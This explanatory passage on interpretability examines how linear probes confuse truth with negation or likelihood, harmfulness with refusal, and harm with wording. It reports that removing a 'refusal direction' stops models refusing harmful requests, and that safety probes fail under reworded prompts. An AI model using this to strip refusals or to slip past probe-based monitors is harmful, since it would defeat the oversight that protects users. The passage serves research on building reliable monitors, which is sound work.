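where g is a general truth direction and h is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. This is the same structure as the essay layer with argument and length. In affirmative statements P always equals T, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them follows whichever signal moves the activations more. It works on negated statements if g is longer than h, and reverses its answers if h is longer.

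*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports both outcomes. Probes trained on affirmative facts were almost perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers also worked on negated statements. Accuracy on affirmative facts was high in all these layers, so it could not be used to identify the layers where probes would also work on negated facts.

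A probe that had learned nothing relevant would have an AUC of about 0.5. These probes had AUCs near 0, so they had learned something systematic, and it behaved exactly like the proxy. The early layers may record which words belong together, such as "Paris" and "France", before the model accounts for "not".

This also helps with an older disagreement. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth probes fail on negated statements, while Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found roughly linear truth representations and supported this finding by intervening on activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and suggested that generalisation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The layer results show that generalisation can also vary between layers of one model, so a probe's failure in one layer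 is not evidence that the model has no general truth direction.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements reduces the correlation to 0, so the difference of class means points along g. *Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger's method with four sets of 354 statements: one about cities, one about Spanish translations, and the negations of each. The researchers fitted a single direction on Qwen3-32B and kept it fixed. On 200 other true or false statements, its AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, with a median of 0.96.

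The direction ranks cases well, but a monitor also needs a threshold for deciding which ones to flag. The direction caught a median of 50% of positive cases when the threshold allowed 1% of negative cases to be flagged, and 76% when it allowed 5%.

Negation separates truth from only one proxy. Another is likelihood, because people write true statements more often than false ones. Negated statements help a little here, since people rarely write that Paris is not in Japan, even though it is true. But an analyst should also test surprising true statements and common false ones, such as popular misconceptions. Probes can also confuse truth with obedience, as the lie-detector tests by von Klinski and colleagues showed, and negation does not test for this.

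### Harmfulness and refusal

In the second case, the target is whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and the proxy is whether the model refuses it. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a *refusal direction* by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

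A well-trained chatbot refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and answers nearly all plainly harmless ones, so the correlation between harmfulness and refusal in such data is close to 1. Contrasting the two kinds of request is therefore not enough to tell whether the resulting direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added the missing combinations, harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

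When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other requests it answered (Zhao and colleagues). When it refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request and to those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt. Activations thus follow harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

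Token position matters because a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction can come from the same training data. *HARC* (2026), for example, computes both from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changes only the token at which it reads the activations.

Steering alone did not separate harmfulness from refusal, because adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, as one would expect if harmfulness causes refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test where the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

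| Request | Answer without steering | Direction added | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Harmfulness, reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Refusal | No |

The first two rows are the most useful. The harmfulness and refusal directions both made models refuse ordinary requests, but only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the cake. The last row shows that the refusal direction can still produce a wrong answer about harm, apparently by making the word "No" more likely.

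A commenter on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, so the direction may represent words of refusal, which are only a proxy for declining to help. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that the effect is fairly shallow.

In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. This is weaker evidence of separation than the question test. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that perpendicular directions can still influence each other under intervention, because later layers may combine them.

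The distinction helps detect prompts that have led a model to comply with a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness clusters, and on Qwen2 it classified 75% of these prompts correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. A detector based on refusal would necessarily do badly on them, since the model did not refuse them.

### Harmful requests and their wording

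Separating harmfulness from refusal can still leave it confounded with other differences between harmful and harmless prompts. These prompts often come from different datasets, so they also differ in wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes for malicious requests had learned this difference in wording.

The probes correctly classified over 98% of test prompts when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so wording alone almost determines the label in these datasets.

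To separate harm from wording, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detected harm should classify the new prompts as benign. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the new prompts to change their structure too. The table gives the accuracy for prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

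| Model | Original prompts | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across all datasets and models, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the structure-preserving rewrites as benign. They were not detecting refusal either, assuming the models would have explained how to make bread. The recovery in the last column shows that structure caused most of the errors. Individual words also had an effect. The false positive rate was 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

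The probes also missed harmful content when the wording was unfamiliar. One probe on Gemma-3-27B, trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from ordinary instructions, scored 99.4% on its own test set and 0.0% on HarmBench. It may have learned to tell questions from commands. It scored 89.8% on new harmless instructions, so testing only for false alarms would have made the probe look reliable.

*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* found a visual version of the problem in AI agents that use web pages. A probe could distinguish clean pages from pages with a malicious banner, but it could reach an equally high AUC when the banner contained only scrambled, meaningless text, and it did not reliably tell the two banners apart. The first AUC is therefore not evidence that the probe detected an attack, although the study notes that these results do not prove the probe ignored the banner's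 content.

Holding out entire datasets is an easy way to expose such failures. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this with 18 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and other attacks, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. If all the collections share a quirk, this test will miss it, so hand-made pairs like the bomb and the bread are still needed.

These results leave some doubt about the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, because nobody has shown that it would pass the structure test. Trigger words alone are unlikely to explain the direction, since it correctly classified harmless requests that the models had refused, presumably often because of an alarming word.

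### Matching the claim to the intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association (A correlates with B), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, changing A would have changed B). Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. A probe that predicts refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. An experiment that changes the layer and alters the refusals supports a claim about the effect of that change on the tested prompts. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the mechanism works the same way on new jailbreaks.

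Interventions can also test whether a feature is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. Suppose an essay grader stores length in two places and uses the larger value. Raising either copy enough raises the grade, so each is sufficient to change it. But neither is necessary, because setting one to zero leaves the other in place and doesn't change the grade of a long essay. Analysts could therefore disagree about whether a copy matters, depending on whether they steered it or deleted it.

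For the essay grader, the claims come out as follows.

| Experiment and result | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts argument on new essays | Argument is decodable from this layer | The layer may hold only length |
| Adding the probe's direction raises the grade | This direction can raise the grade | The direction may include length, or the grader may not normally use it |
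| Erasing argument changes the grades | Something that predicts argument affects the grade | It may be length |
| Erasing argument changes nothing | These grades do not depend on what was erased at this layer | The grader may have a second copy, a nonlinear form or an earlier use |
| A better argument of equal length gets a better grade | The grader responds to the edit, and not because of length | The edit may have changed an unnamed proxy |

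Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects ambiguous wording as much as mistaken claims.

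Counterfactual claims about a single case are the hardest to support. A pupil may ask whether an essay would have received a better grade if it had been better argued. The analyst can change the grading model's activations, rerun it and see exactly how the grade changes. This answers the pupil's question only if the altered activations match those the model would have computed from a better-argued version of the essay. The surest way to answer the question is to write that version at the same length and have the model grade it.
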